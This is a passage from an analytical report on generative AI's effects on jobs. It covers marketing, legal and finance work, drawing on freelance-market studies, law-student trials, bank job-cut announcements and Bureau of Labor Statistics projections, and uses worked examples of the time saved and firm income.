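Lee and colleagues argue that the bottleneck is now finding out which adverts work, rather than writing them. In the email tests, people still wrote the originals, reviewed the AI versions before launch and decided what to measure. Among Upwork posts that involved AI, requests for AI-written text became less common between 2023 and 2025, while requests for managing social media campaigns and automating marketing became more common.

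Checking can use up most of the time saved. Suppose a copywriter used to spend ten hours writing ten versions of an email. She now spends two hours writing two, and AI turns them into 40 more. Someone has to check that each version sounds like the brand, has the right price and makes no claim the company can't legally defend. If she spends ten minutes checking each of the 40, the whole job takes 8 hours 40 minutes, a saving of only 13%. In industries such as medicines or consumer credit, legal review of 40 versions could easily cost more than writing ten.

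The change may leave freelancers in a weaker position than staff, since clients may expect to pay less for checking than for writing. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, of whom 21 used AI in their work, 16 thought it was replacing tasks, jobs or demand, and 13 were in both groups. One graphic designer said AI can now make logos in 15 minutes that used to take three to five days. Thirty interviews can't show how common this is, but they show why a freelancer might adopt a tool that reduces the price of their work.

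### Salaried staff

Official statistics are poorly suited to this field because they count copywriters together with other writers and authors, and marketing specialists together with market research analysts. Exposure scores don't solve this problem. In the Chicago Fed comparison, employment grew strongly among market research analysts and marketing specialists but shrank among advertising sales agents, who have nearly the same exposure score.

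Pay doesn't give a clear signal either. Adobe, which sells design software, compiled official pay figures in its *Economic state of creative professions*. Over ten years, after inflation, pay fell by 1.2% for graphic designers and 10.1% for film and video editors, and rose by 2.4% for editors and 17.8% for web and digital interface designers. Most of that decade came before ChatGPT. Film and video editors had the largest fall of the four, though video is the creative work that freelance clients now ask for more often.

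Advertising groups have cut staff, but mergers and lost clients make their totals hard to use as evidence about AI. Omnicom took over its rival Interpublic in November 2025 and soon announced about 4,000 job cuts. A merged company needs only one finance department and one head office, so it would cut jobs even if nobody used AI. When a large client moves to another agency, staff numbers change at both agencies, but the industry's total does not. A forecaster would need figures for creative staff alone, adjusted for acquisitions, to learn much about AI from an agency's headcount.

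In its August 2026 projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics says generative AI may limit demand for some jobs in arts, design, entertainment, sports and media. It projects that employment in sales occupations, which include advertising sales agents, will fall 1.4% by 2035, partly because of AI. Its previous projections, for 2024 to 2034, showed the number of graphic designers growing 2%, from 265,900 to 271,500, with about 20,000 openings a year, according to O*NET's *Wisconsin Employment Trends*. As with developers, most of those openings (about 97%) come from the need to replace people who leave.

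### Do freelance results apply to salaried jobs?

Freelance results are a better guide to which tasks AI affects first than to how many salaried jobs will be lost. Hui and colleagues warn against applying their percentages to ordinary employment, where contracts last longer and each job combines many tasks. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* makes the same point, giving meetings, managing staff and dealing with clients as examples of work that AI can't fully take over. The average freelancer in the Upwork study earned only about $200 a month on the platform, so even a large fall in work there rarely means the loss of a full-time job.

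Freelance work can also shrink because salaried staff take it over. If a marketing manager uses AI to write articles that the company used to buy, the freelancer loses the work and the manager's job may become more secure. Adding the freelance losses to an estimate of salaried losses would then get the direction of AI's effect on the manager wrong.

The freelance figures can still give a rough upper limit for a particular team. Suppose 12 salaried marketers spend a quarter of their time writing copy, and the need for human copywriting falls by 30%, as freelance job posts for writing did in 2023. That frees 7.5% of their time, or 0.9 of a job. If one or two people leave the team each year, the employer could make the whole reduction by not replacing one of them. The unfilled job would probably be a junior one.

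## Legal jobs

A lawyer who files an AI draft in court is responsible for every citation in it, so the draft needs more checking than marketing copy usually does. Lawyers also often bill by the hour, so a tool that saves hours can reduce a firm's income. Both facts make it harder to estimate changes in the number of jobs from the time saved.

### Which legal tasks AI can do

Official job descriptions, such as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* and *Lawyers*, list each occupation's main duties. The table sorts those duties, along with the typical work of junior associates (salaried lawyers in their first years) and support staff such as secretaries and billing clerks. The sorting is a judgement and assumes a current AI system that can search the firm's own files.

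| Group | AI does reliably, with spot checks | AI drafts, but someone must check everything | People still do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paralegals | Sorting and summarising documents, routine letters | Legal research, standard contracts | Obtaining sworn statements, interviewing witnesses, helping at trials |
| Junior associates | Finding clauses in piles of contracts, comparing versions | Research memos, first drafts of court filings | Questioning clients about facts, taking part in negotiations |
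| Senior lawyers | Summaries of long case files | Outlines of arguments | Advising clients, appearing in court, winning new business |
| Support staff | Transcribing, formatting, scheduling | Invoices, marketing text | Looking after visitors, handling staff problems |

Most of the billable work of paralegals and junior associates is research and drafting. AI produces useful results for both, but a person must check them before they can be used safely, so the time saved depends on how long the checking takes.

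### Trials with law students and lawyers

Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) gave legal drafting assignments to 59 law students and let some of them use GPT-4. According to the summary in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), those students worked much faster, but the quality of their work changed little or not at all. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025), also a second-hand account, describes the improvement as dramatic. The gain was mainly in speed, so a forecaster shouldn't also assume a large gain in quality.

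The effect of AI also depends on the kind of help it gives. Nielsen and colleagues (2024) had 206 law students read legal complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. Students given AI highlighting finished 30% sooner with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone saved no time and didn't improve the work. One likely reason is that careful readers have to check a summary against the original text, while highlights direct them to the text itself.

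Newer tools have done better on quality. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues had 127 law students do six legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with Vincent AI (a legal product that looks up sources before it answers), or without AI. Both tools improved the quality of the students' work, and productivity rose in five of the six tasks, by 34% to 140%. Students who used o1-preview handed in some invented material, while those who used Vincent AI handed in about as much of it as students who worked without AI.

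The most recent trial, from July 2026, is about default judgments, which are rulings against people who never responded to a lawsuit. In debt cases, somebody should check that the collector's paperwork supports the claim. The team built an assistant that highlights and cites the relevant passages, and people who used it were faster and more accurate. The researchers suggest theirs may be the first study to show both gains on a legal task, although Schwarcz and colleagues had already found gains in speed and quality with students.

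Much of this evidence comes from students doing short, self-contained exercises. Tan and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with only four practising lawyers and did not measure the change in accuracy. None of these studies shows what happened to hours billed or hiring.

### Checking, confidentiality and licences

Early tests of AI legal research found many errors. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) cites a study in which the research tools of Lexis and Westlaw, the two main legal databases, gave incorrect information 17% to 34% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-4. In a harder test reported in *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), experienced defenders in New Jersey asked Google's NotebookLM 100 questions and found problems in 66% of the answers, even though it had access to a small set of relevant briefs.

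These rates determine how much time a lawyer saves. Suppose a research question takes 60 minutes without AI. With AI, the lawyer spends 5 minutes asking and 20 minutes checking, then does the full 60 minutes of research if the answer is wrong. The average time is 25 minutes plus 60 minutes times the error rate. The lawyer saves 41% of the time at a 17% error rate and 24% at 34%, but takes 8% longer at 66%. The last figure is too high because many of the problems the defenders found probably needed only a correction. Current systems also make fewer mistakes than those in the tests. But even with no errors, asking and checking would take 25 minutes, which limits the saving to 58%.

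Lawyers have to check what AI writes for them. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Judges across the US have since issued more than 100 orders on AI, some banning AI-written filings and others requiring lawyers to disclose them. In Formal Opinion 512, the American Bar Association tells lawyers to verify what AI produces and to supervise how their staff use it.

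Confidentiality limits which AI tools a lawyer can use. Conversations between lawyers and clients are normally privileged, meaning that the other side can't demand to see them. Details that a lawyer types into a commercial AI service may lose that protection, as *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* points out. Large firms can pay for private systems with strict contracts, but a two-person office may have to go without AI or risk losing that protection.

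Licensing rules protect lawyers more directly. Each state's highest court decides who may practise law there, and most states allow only lawyers to own law firms. An AI company can therefore sell software to lawyers, or forms to the public, but it can't represent a client in court.

These rules require a licensed lawyer to take responsibility for the work but don't require a junior lawyer to write the first draft, so they protect senior lawyers' jobs better than those of associates or paralegals. The duty to check does create some junior work, since partners can hand the first round of checking to associates.

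### What a 20% time saving does to a firm's income

Suppose a firm has ten associates who each bill 1,800 hours a year at $500 an hour, which brings in $9 million. Pay and overheads cost $540,000 per associate, and the partners keep the remaining $3.6 million. If AI cuts the time each case takes by 20%, the same cases need 14,400 hours instead of 18,000, which is the work of eight associates. The table leaves out the cost of the AI.

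| Fees and workload | Associates | Income | Costs | Left for partners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | 10 | $9.0m | $5.4m | $3.6m |
| Hourly fees, same cases | 10 | $7.2m | $5.4m | $1.8m |
| Hourly fees, same cases | 8 | $7.2m | $4.3m | $2.9m |
| Hourly fees, 25% more cases | 10 | $9.0m | $5.4m | $3.6m |
| Fixed fees, same cases | 10 | $9.0m | $5.4m | $3.6m |
| Fixed fees, same cases | 8 | $9.0m | $4.3m | $4.7m |
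| Fixed fees, 25% more cases | 10 | $11.3m | $5.4m | $5.9m |

Under hourly billing with no new cases, AI halves the partners' income, so they have good reason to delay using it. If they do use it, cutting two associates is worth about $1.1 million to them, the same as under fixed fees. Hourly billing can delay job losses by slowing adoption, but it doesn't protect associates once clients insist that their lawyers use AI.

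Hourly and fixed fees also affect demand differently. Under hourly fees, a case that cost the client $50,000 now costs $40,000. The firm needs 25% more cases to keep ten associates busy, and clients will bring that many if their demand elasticity is 1. Under fixed fees the price stays the same, so clients have no reason to buy more. Two of the ten jobs disappear unless the firm wins cases from rivals or competition forces fees down. A firm that bills by the hour can get the same result as under fixed fees by raising its rate to $625, if clients accept it.

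Clients may not accept it for long. Formal Opinion 512 says that lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the time they actually spend, and that charging the old fixed fee for much faster work may be unreasonable. LawFuel's *Ropes & Gray Gives Juniors 400 Hours to Learn AI* (2026) reports that the telecoms company AT&T is already cutting its list of outside law firms, which should give it more bargaining power over those that remain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also expects price competition to make firms reconsider how they staff cases.

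A client can also do the work itself. If a company's own lawyers use AI to review its contracts, the outside firm loses the whole fee instead of a fifth of it. That may reduce the number of associates without reducing the number of lawyers, because the company may hire some of those associates.

Ropes & Gray gives its junior lawyers 400 hours each to learn AI. At $500 an hour, that is up to $200,000 in lost billing per junior. The cost is lower if the firm did not have enough paid work to fill those hours, which is quite possible if AI has taken over some of it. Either way, the firm now pays for training that clients used to fund through routine work.

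### Who is getting hired

Law firms and other legal-services employers have been adding jobs. Mehta's FindLaw article, *Legal Hiring Is Up. Just Not for Everyone*, reports that they had 1,245,200 in July 2026, up 1.8% in a year, compared with growth of about half a percent for all US payrolls in the year to October. Law360's *US Legal Sector Jobs Reached Record High In October* reports that the industry gained another 2,400 jobs that month.

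Because this is an industry count, it misses the 49% of lawyers and 26% of paralegals who work outside legal services. When a lawyer moves from a firm to a client's legal department, the count falls, although the number of lawyers hasn't changed.

Hiring of law graduates fell slightly. The National Association for Law Placement (NALP) found that 92.8% of 2025 law graduates whose status it knew had jobs by March 2026, the second-highest rate on record. But the number with jobs fell by 7.7% to 32,619, and firms with more than 500 lawyers hired 6,588, about 540 fewer than the year before. That was the first fall at these firms since the class of 2014.

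However, the graduating class was 7.0% smaller. If the largest firms had hired the same share of it as in the previous year, they would have taken about 6,630 graduates, only about 40 more than they did. The smaller class doesn't fully explain the fall, because these firms hire fewer than one graduate in five and could have found 540 more to hire. But the share changed so little that the data don't show that graduates' chances at these firms got noticeably worse.

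The largest firms also recruit early. They usually make offers to students who have worked for them over a summer, and they choose those students a year or more before graduation. Most of the 2025 graduates at these firms therefore got their summer places before coding or legal agents existed. The number of summer places offered for 2027 would be a much better guide to what firms expect from AI. Causes other than AI also affect graduate hiring. Law360's *Law Grad Employment Remains High As BigLaw Drives Hires* reports that federal government hiring of 2025 graduates fell sharply.

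Firms may be replacing beginners with experienced recruits. Mehta cites a NALP Foundation survey of 141 US and Canadian firms, which hired 3,296 experienced associates from other firms and 3,039 new associates in 2025. That is consistent with weaker demand for juniors, but one year's figures can't show whether hiring has shifted. LawFuel's *BigLaw Is Hiring Engineers While Cutting Junior Lawyers* (2026) reports that the law firm Cooley is recruiting for 14 technology posts, which is far too few to explain 540 missing graduate jobs.

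The payroll studies of 22-to-25-year-olds don't settle the question either. Becoming a lawyer usually takes seven years of study after high school, so most new associates are at least 25. A paralegal can start with a two-year degree, so weak hiring of paralegals would show up in that age group much more than weak hiring of lawyers would.

Evidence on paralegals conflicts. In the UK, paralegal vacancies have fallen by more than 60% since 2023 while the number of qualified solicitors has kept growing, according to The Global Recruiter's *AI Reduces Entry-Level Legal Hiring* (2026). However, UK vacancies in general were still high in early 2023, and fewer adverts don't necessarily mean fewer paralegals. In the US, official figures show the number of paralegals rising from 366,200 in 2023 to 376,200 in 2024. The household survey has a longer series, but it is erratic. In FRED's *Employed full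 time* table, the number of full-time paralegals rises 31%, from 238,000 in 2003 to 311,000 in 2005. If the series fell by that much today, the fall could be noise, but a forecaster could easily attribute it to AI.

Support staff seem to be losing the most jobs. The law firm K&L Gates announced in July 2026 that it would cut about 10% of its support staff. *K&L Gates to axe 10% of support staff* (Winter, 2026) lists similar cuts at Clifford Chance, Baker McKenzie and BCLP. Clifford Chance and Baker McKenzie gave AI as one reason among several. In the statement Winter quotes, K&L Gates's managing partner described a review of the firm's structure and did not mention AI. Support staff don't bill clients, so saving their time lowers a firm's costs without lowering its income, however it charges. We should therefore expect firms to cut these jobs before associates' jobs.

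The largest recent layoff in the legal industry comes from the closure of a New York firm, Weil, Gotshal & Manges, and has no obvious link to AI. The firm is laying off 888 people in New York and 107 in California after a string of partners left and merger talks failed (Li (2026), *Weil Gotshal gives notice of intent to lay off nearly 1K employees*). Hundreds of its lawyers have already found jobs with rivals, but recruiters expect its support staff to have a harder time, according to Law360's *Weil's 1,000 Staff Face 'Absorption' Issue In Hunt For Roles*. The 995 layoffs equal about 40% of the industry's job gain in October, so they could make the official figures for early 2027 look worse than the market is.

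### The official projections

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has published three sets of ten-year projections since 2024. The table shows projected growth in each.

| Group | 2023 to 2033 | 2024 to 2034 | 2025 to 2035 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All US jobs | 4.0% | 3.1% | 3.5% |
| All legal occupations | 3.7% | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Lawyers | 5.2% | 4.2% | 5% |
| Legal occupations except lawyers | 1.4% | 0.4% | about 0% |

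The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025) projects that paralegal jobs will grow by only 1.2%, because AI reduces the time people spend reviewing documents. The bureau's 2024–34 projections lower that growth to 0.2%. *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026) again gives AI as a reason for the weak growth, citing its use in contract review, research and discovery (the exchange of evidence before a trial).

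The bureau's projected growth rate fell by about one percentage point for paralegals, for lawyers and for all US jobs. Nearly all of the change comes from the bureau expecting slower growth in the whole labour force, mostly because the population is ageing. The lower projections for legal jobs therefore don't show that the bureau has become more worried about AI.

In the third set, the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its growth projections slightly for legal occupations and for the economy as a whole. *Will AI Replace Lawyers?* (The Professions Cloud, 2026), a secondary source, gives a rounded figure of 5% for lawyers. If lawyers still hold 61% of legal jobs, as they did in 2024, employment in the other legal occupations would change by between −1.2% and +0.4%, depending on the rounding. The gap in projected growth between lawyers and other legal workers is now at least four percentage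 points, slightly wider than before. The bureau may expect AI to replace more support work, but the wider gap could also come from changes in other legal occupations, such as court reporters.

These projections can quickly go out of date. The first set projected 370,500 paralegals in 2033, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' count for 2024 was already 5,700 higher. Some of the increase may come from new survey data rather than hiring. Faster AI progress would push the number down, and the bureau warns that its methods are unlikely to work well if technology advances much faster than it has in the past.

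The bureau's 2024 to 2034 projections include about 39,300 openings a year for paralegals. As with developers, most of these come from the need to replace people who leave. If employers left one in ten of the openings unfilled, the number of paralegals would fall by about 10% in a decade without any layoffs.

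## Finance jobs

Banks and insurers have a stronger reason to cut jobs when AI saves staff time than law firms that bill by the hour. They mostly earn interest, premiums and fees that don't depend on staff hours, so they keep the savings, while the law firms lose income. AI affects some kinds of finance work more than others, so the table sorts the main tasks. As with legal work, the sorting is a judgement and assumes a current AI system.

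| Work | AI does or drafts | People still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operations and compliance | Matching payments to records, routine customer questions, call summaries, first checks on new customers | Clearing suspicious cases, showing regulators who approved what |
| Junior investment banking and research | Summaries of company reports, comparison tables, first drafts of valuations and slides | Checking figures a client will rely on, dealing with clients |
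| Credit and insurance assessment | Reading accounts and damage photographs, first estimates | Disputed claims, unusual borrowers, testing the model itself |
| Financial advice | Savings plans, portfolio suggestions, meeting notes | Winning clients' trust, answering for bad advice |
| Accounting and audit | Matching invoices, reading contracts, writing up checks | Judging unusual items, signing the audit opinion |

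Rules on models and record-keeping limit the use of AI more in finance than in marketing. Bank supervisors expect banks to test the models behind their lending and risk decisions, and to have each one checked by staff who didn't build it. US lenders must also tell consumers the specific reasons for turning them down. Both duties are hard to meet with a language model, which may give different answers to the same question. A bank can avoid much of the problem by having AI collect and summarise the evidence while a person or a simpler model decides. That saves less time than full automation, but the bank can still explain each decision.

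### Operations and compliance

Operations staff carry out what bankers and customers have agreed, for example by settling trades. Toulon (2026) argues in *AI's impact on operations has been brutally efficient* that this work is easy to automate because it follows set procedures. Toulon quotes Marianne Lake, then head of JPMorgan's consumer bank, who said in May 2025 that the operations team was "at the tip of the spear" in using AI. Crosman (2026) reports in *AI is starting to replace humans in operations, analyst jobs* that banks are freezing hiring in some areas as they deploy more AI.

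Anna Cross, finance director of the British bank Barclays, said that better customer-facing technology had reduced call-centre volumes by 10% in a year (Mawson, 2026, *Barclays calls AI 'icing on the cake' as it culls jobs*). If calls took as long as before, a centre with 1,000 agents would now need about 900. But customer-facing technology can include ordinary app features, such as a button that freezes a lost card, so generative AI may have played only a small part.

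The effect of call summaries is easier to isolate. Generative AI summarised more than 8 million Barclays customer calls between October 2025 and February 2026, according to *全球大行正“达成共识”*, 董静's Chinese-language account of Bloomberg's reporting. If each summary saves an agent one minute, that is about 133,000 hours in four months, the working time of roughly 240 people at a bank with about 93,000 staff.

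Compliance staff check customers' identities, look for fraud and report to regulators, so their number depends on what regulators demand as well as on AI. In 2020, US regulators ordered Citi to repair its risk controls and data. Its headcount grew from 210,000 in late 2020 to 240,000 two years later, partly because it hired data experts and project managers for the repairs, according to People Matters' *Citi may cut more jobs after eliminating 7,000 roles, automates 100+ processes*. Citi's chief executive says the work is now 90% complete, and the bank is cutting some of those posts. It has also marked more than 100 processes for automation. Both changes remove the same kinds of job, so it isn't possible to tell from the total how many jobs each one removed.

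### Job cuts at four banks

The table compares what four banks announced with their headcount since. None of them gave a number for the jobs that AI would replace.

| Bank | Announced | Period | What management says about AI | Headcount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barclays | About 5,000 fewer jobs | 2026 programme | "Icing on the cake" | About 93,000; 1,000 of the jobs had gone by June 2026 |
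| Citi | 20,000 fewer jobs | To the end of 2026 | Technology is one of several reasons | 240,000 in late 2022, 219,000 in mid-2026 |
| Standard Chartered | Over 7,000 fewer corporate-function jobs | To 2030 | Cuts accompany more AI and automation | Too early to compare |
| Bank of America | A steady total | No end date | AI should raise efficiency | Down almost 1% in the year to mid-2026 |

In October, Barclays' chief executive, C. S. Venkatakrishnan, was asked how many of the bank's job cuts were due to AI. He said that investment in technology and simpler processes was driving "the bulk of the efficiency gains" so far, according to the Guardian, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Barclays to Cut About 5,000 Jobs as Executives Cite AI Productivity Gains* (2026). If "the bulk" means more than half, and applies to jobs as well as savings, AI accounts for fewer than 2,500 of the 5,000 job cuts, or under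 3% of staff. *AI is coming for bankers* (Cameron, 2026) quotes Carsten Maple, a professor at the University of Warwick, who also thinks it would be wrong to attribute all the cuts to AI.

The savings target supports the same conclusion. Barclays expects the programme to save more than £1.1 billion in 2027, or over £220,000 for each of the 5,000 jobs. If a typical post costs the bank £80,000 a year, the job cuts would save £400 million, and the rest would have to come from elsewhere. Barclays had already cut 5,000 jobs in 2023 (Fortune, 2024). It may not need to dismiss many people this time. If 7% of its staff leave each year, that is about 6,500 people, more than the planned reduction.

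Citi's target of 20,000 job cuts predates the current talk of AI. Bautzer, in *Citigroup To Finish Sweeping Overhaul This Week After 5,000 Layoffs*, reports it alongside a reorganisation that reduced the layers of management from 13 to 8. News stories have since reported 5,000 cuts from that reorganisation, 1,000 in January 2026 and 7,000 since late 2025. Fortune (2026) describes the 1,000 as part of the 20,000. Adding all three figures to the target gives 33,000, but headcount has fallen by only 21,000 from its peak.

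Citi's total headcount will also soon be harder to interpret. The bank planned to have about 180,000 staff by the end of 2026, with 40,000 of the reduction coming from the stock market listing of its Mexican bank (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). Bloomberg's *Citi CEO Warns of More Job Cuts* (2026) put headcount at 226,000 in January. Subtracting the 7,000 cuts gives the mid-2026 figure of 219,000, so that figure seems to still include the Mexican staff. When they leave, Citi's headcount will fall by about 18% without anyone losing a job.

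Some of the work has moved abroad. Butcher (2026), in *Citi's 2026 layoffs have been more frequent and widespread than we thought*, reports that Citi automated some of the posts it cut in the US, moved some offshore and did both with others. It is hiring project managers in Costa Rica, for example. Citi's spokesperson also cited progress on the regulatory repairs as a reason for the cuts, so automation and relocation don't account for all of them. If a bank closes 100 posts in Florida and opens 60 in Costa Rica, its US job count falls by 100 but its worldwide count falls by only 40, and automation probably explains at most 40 of the cuts.

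Five large US banks together cut more than 10,000 staff in the second quarter of 2026, the largest quarterly fall since at least 2020, according to 金融界's *交易业务狂赚也挡不住“瘦身潮”* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the banks' results. Citi cut 5,000 of them, so nearly half of the fall came from a bank that was finishing a large regulatory project. JPMorgan's headcount rose slightly in the same quarter, even though its operations staff were among the keenest users of AI. Wells Fargo's finance director said that technology, especially AI, was helping the bank operate with fewer people and that he expected further gains.

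Job cuts also tend to be less common than companies expect. Mawson cites McKinsey surveys of companies in general. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce headcount over the following year, but only 14% reported a reduction a year later. In 2026, 39% expected one. If the ratio of reported to expected reductions stays the same, about 17% of companies will cut jobs because of AI by late 2027.

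### Junior bankers and auditors

Investment banks hire graduates as analysts, who build valuations, compare companies and prepare slides for senior bankers. AI can now draft much of this. Debasish Patnaik, a senior partner at the consultancy McKinsey, said in June 2026 that banks were cutting their intake of junior analysts by up to two-thirds, 董静 reports. Two-thirds is the maximum cut rather than the average, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI. Patnaik doesn't expect banks to stop hiring graduates, because analysts go on to become managing directors and banks can't easily hire people with senior judgement from outside.

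A bank might cut analyst recruitment by two-thirds even if it expects AI to save only about a fifth of its analysts' time. Suppose it has 300 analysts in three yearly classes of 100. If it recruits 33 people this year instead of 100, it will have 233 analysts, a fall of 22%, and can then stay near that number by recruiting nearly 80 a year. If it instead recruits 33 a year for three years, it will have 99 analysts, which would need a far larger time saving or much less work. Both plans start with the same cut, so one year's intake isn't enough to tell which one a bank has chosen.

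Weak business doesn't explain the cuts well. In the third quarter of 2026, investment banking fees were 21% higher than a year earlier at Goldman Sachs and 14% higher at JPMorgan, though 11% lower at Bank of America, according to Butcher's *Only Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and Nomura didn't mention cost cuts*. The president of a student finance society at Warwick told Bloomberg that banks used to recruit more people when they did well. However, banks choose many analysts a year or more before the analysts start work, so the 2026 intake partly reflects what banks expected in 2025. Goldman warned in October 2025 that it would hire more slowly.

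Not every bank is cutting its intake. Bank of America planned to take on 2,000 summer interns and 2,000 new full-time employees in June 2026 while keeping its total headcount steady. It can do this by leaving other vacancies unfilled. That would favour young workers over experienced ones, whereas the payroll records show the opposite pattern.

In auditing, AI could create junior work. Auditors usually check a sample of a company's transactions. Suppose a company has 100,000 transactions and a junior spends half an hour on each of 60, for a total of 30 hours. AI could scan all 100,000 and flag the unusual ones. If it flags 200 and each takes 15 minutes to resolve, the junior spends 50 hours. If it flags only 50, the junior spends 12.5 hours. The effect on audit jobs therefore depends heavily on how many false alarms the AI raises, and on whether clients will pay for a more thorough audit.

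Auditors must also record their evidence so that someone else can follow it, and a named partner or firm signs the opinion and can be sued if it is wrong. As in law, these duties protect partners' jobs more than trainees'. To judge demand for junior auditors, a forecaster needs the number of audit trainees alone. Total graduate recruitment at the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) also includes tax and consulting, so a slump in consulting could shrink the intake while audit work holds up.

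### Why one technology gives opposite projections

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected AI to affect every occupation in the next table, but it projected that some would shrink and others would grow. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) explains the bureau's reasons.

| Occupation | Jobs in 2023 | Projected change to 2033 | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
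| Car-damage appraisers | 10,500 | −9.2% | Software estimates damage from photographs |
| Claims adjusters, examiners and investigators | 345,200 | −4.4% | Drones take the photographs and AI drafts the payout estimate |
| Credit analysts | 73,700 | −3.9% | Combining data into a score is the core of the job |
| Financial and investment analysts | 347,400 | +9.5% | People still make many investment decisions |
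| Personal financial advisers | 321,000 | +17.1% | An ageing population needs more advice |

The difference comes mostly from demand. Storms and accidents determine how many claims an insurer has to settle, so cheaper claims handling doesn't lead to more claims. If AI cuts the time per claim by 10%, the insurer needs about 10% fewer adjusters. Credit analysis is similar because it is a tiny part of a loan's cost. If analysing a $1 million business loan costs $2,000 and AI halves that, the borrower saves at most 0.1% of the loan, which is unlikely to persuade anyone to borrow more. Demand for financial advice, by contrast, grows as people retire with savings to manage, so advisers can become more productive without losing jobs.

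The Bureau of Labor Statistics' next projections, for 2024 to 2034, were worse for both adjusters and advisers. They show the number of adjusters falling by 5.1%, or 18,200 jobs, which implies about 357,000 adjusters in 2024, some 12,000 more than in 2023. The occupation therefore seems to have grown in the first year of a projected ten-year decline, though part of the increase could come from new survey data. O*NET's *National Employment Trends* gives 326,000 financial advisers in 2024 and 357,200 in 2034, a rise of 9.6%. A year earlier, the bureau had projected 375,900 by 2033. The projected growth rate for advisers fell by 7.5 percentage points, while the rate for all US jobs fell by only 0.9, so slower growth in the labour force can't explain most of the change.

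A fairly small additional time saving could remove the remaining growth. If advisers spent 9% less time on each client than the bureau allowed for, and clients bought no extra advice, the number of advisers would stay at about 326,000.

In its latest projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects office and administrative support to lose 752,100 jobs, or 4.0%, from 2025 to 2035, the most of any major occupational group, partly because of AI. The group includes brokerage clerks and loan clerks, whose work is close to bank operations. O*NET's *Browse by Industry* lists both as declining, along with credit analysts and claims adjusters. Replacing people who leave still creates openings, including about 20,900 a year for claims adjusters.

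The forecast for advisers depends on older clients continuing to prefer a human adviser. Machovec and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found older adults made very limited use of robo-advisers (apps that give automated financial advice) and a 2023 survey in which only 5.9% of users were in their sixties or older. Both predate today's AI systems, which can discuss a client's circumstances at length. Age may also matter less than when people were born. A robo-adviser user who was 48 in 2023 will be 58 in 2033, and may not switch to a human adviser.

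HSBC appears to expect its affluent customers to accept AI. According to Cameron, Bloomberg reported in October 2026 that the bank would cut the number of financial advisers in its UK wealth business by 70% and use AI to serve these clients more efficiently. This is only one business in one country, and its former advisers may take clients to other firms, so the occupation could shrink much less than HSBC's adviser workforce. The number of clients who stay with HSBC over the next year or two will be better evidence about trust in AI advice than the surveys behind the American projections.

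## How job forecasts are made and what they say

The official projection for financial advisers and HSBC's reported plan to cut them come from different methods, which tend to go wrong in different ways. Forecasters also use exposure scores, surveys of experts and predictions by people who build AI.

### Official projections

BLS builds its ten-year projections from the top down. It first projects the labour force, mostly from population trends. It then assumes full employment in the final year, so the number of jobs is roughly the labour force minus people briefly between jobs. Next it divides those jobs among industries, and each industry's jobs among occupations. Analysts account for AI mainly at the last step, by raising or lowering an occupation's share of an industry's jobs if they have convincing evidence of a lasting change.

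In its August 2026 results, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that total employment will grow by 3.5%, from 170.3 million in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035. It grew by 10.9% over the previous decade. The Bureau projects that computer and mathematical occupations will grow by 7.3% and that office and administrative support will shrink by 4.0%. It also projects that the industry group that includes law firms, advertising agencies and research companies will grow by 8.6%, or 926,700 jobs.

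These projections can't show an economy-wide loss of jobs to AI because they assume full employment. The bureau explains that if AI let every industry produce 10% more per worker, projected output would be higher and job numbers would stay the same. If its analysts decided that AI would remove another million office jobs, the projections would put about a million more people in other occupations. The 3.5% mostly reflects how many people will be available for work, so it isn't evidence that AI won't cause unemployment. The bureau itself says the numbers are not a forecast.

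The bureau also assumes that productivity will grow about as fast as it has in the past. It says it has no data on how AI will affect productivity in different industries, and that any estimate would be highly speculative. As a result, its projections change slowly. *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34*, the previous set, projected that office support jobs would fall by 3.9%, almost the same as the current projection, although AI improved a great deal in the year between them.

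The Bureau of Labor Statistics' (BLS) *Occupational Projections Evaluation* found that for 2006 to 2016 the bureau correctly projected whether an occupation would grow or decline 78% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because if 70% of occupations had grown in that decade, predicting growth for all of them would have been right 70% of the time. An older BLS check was stricter because it compared growth categories such as "faster than average". Of 338 occupations, 87 ended up in the projected category and another 100 were one category away. Twelve were five categories away, meaning that the bureau had projected very fast growth and the occupation shrank, or the reverse.

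*How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?* (Heppner, 2025) found that BLS often gets the direction right but has understated the total change in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. In one extreme case, BLS projected 23% growth for data scientists, but their number grew by 553%. BLS now projects that office support jobs will shrink by 4%, which is 7.5 percentage points worse than its projection for total employment. If that gap were two or three times as large, office support would shrink by 12% to 19%. The factor describes the whole job mix, so applying it to every occupation would be a mistake, but it is a good reason to put a wide range around any single BLS projection.

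The economist Maxim Massenkoff used a language model to turn decades of BLS occupational outlooks into numbers. According to Marginal Revolution's *Predicting Job Loss?* (2025), occupations that BLS expected to grow strongly did grow more than the others, but extending the previous decade's trend predicted growth almost as well. Trend extension is therefore the baseline for judging more elaborate forecasts.

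The full-employment assumption fails when the final year of a projection falls in a slump. BLS (2015) reported that the severity of the Great Recession had made its projections to 2006, 2008 and 2010 hard to evaluate. It singled out large errors in construction and manufacturing, while the projections for services were more accurate. That is mildly encouraging for forecasts of knowledge work, most of which is in services.

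### From exposure scores to job losses

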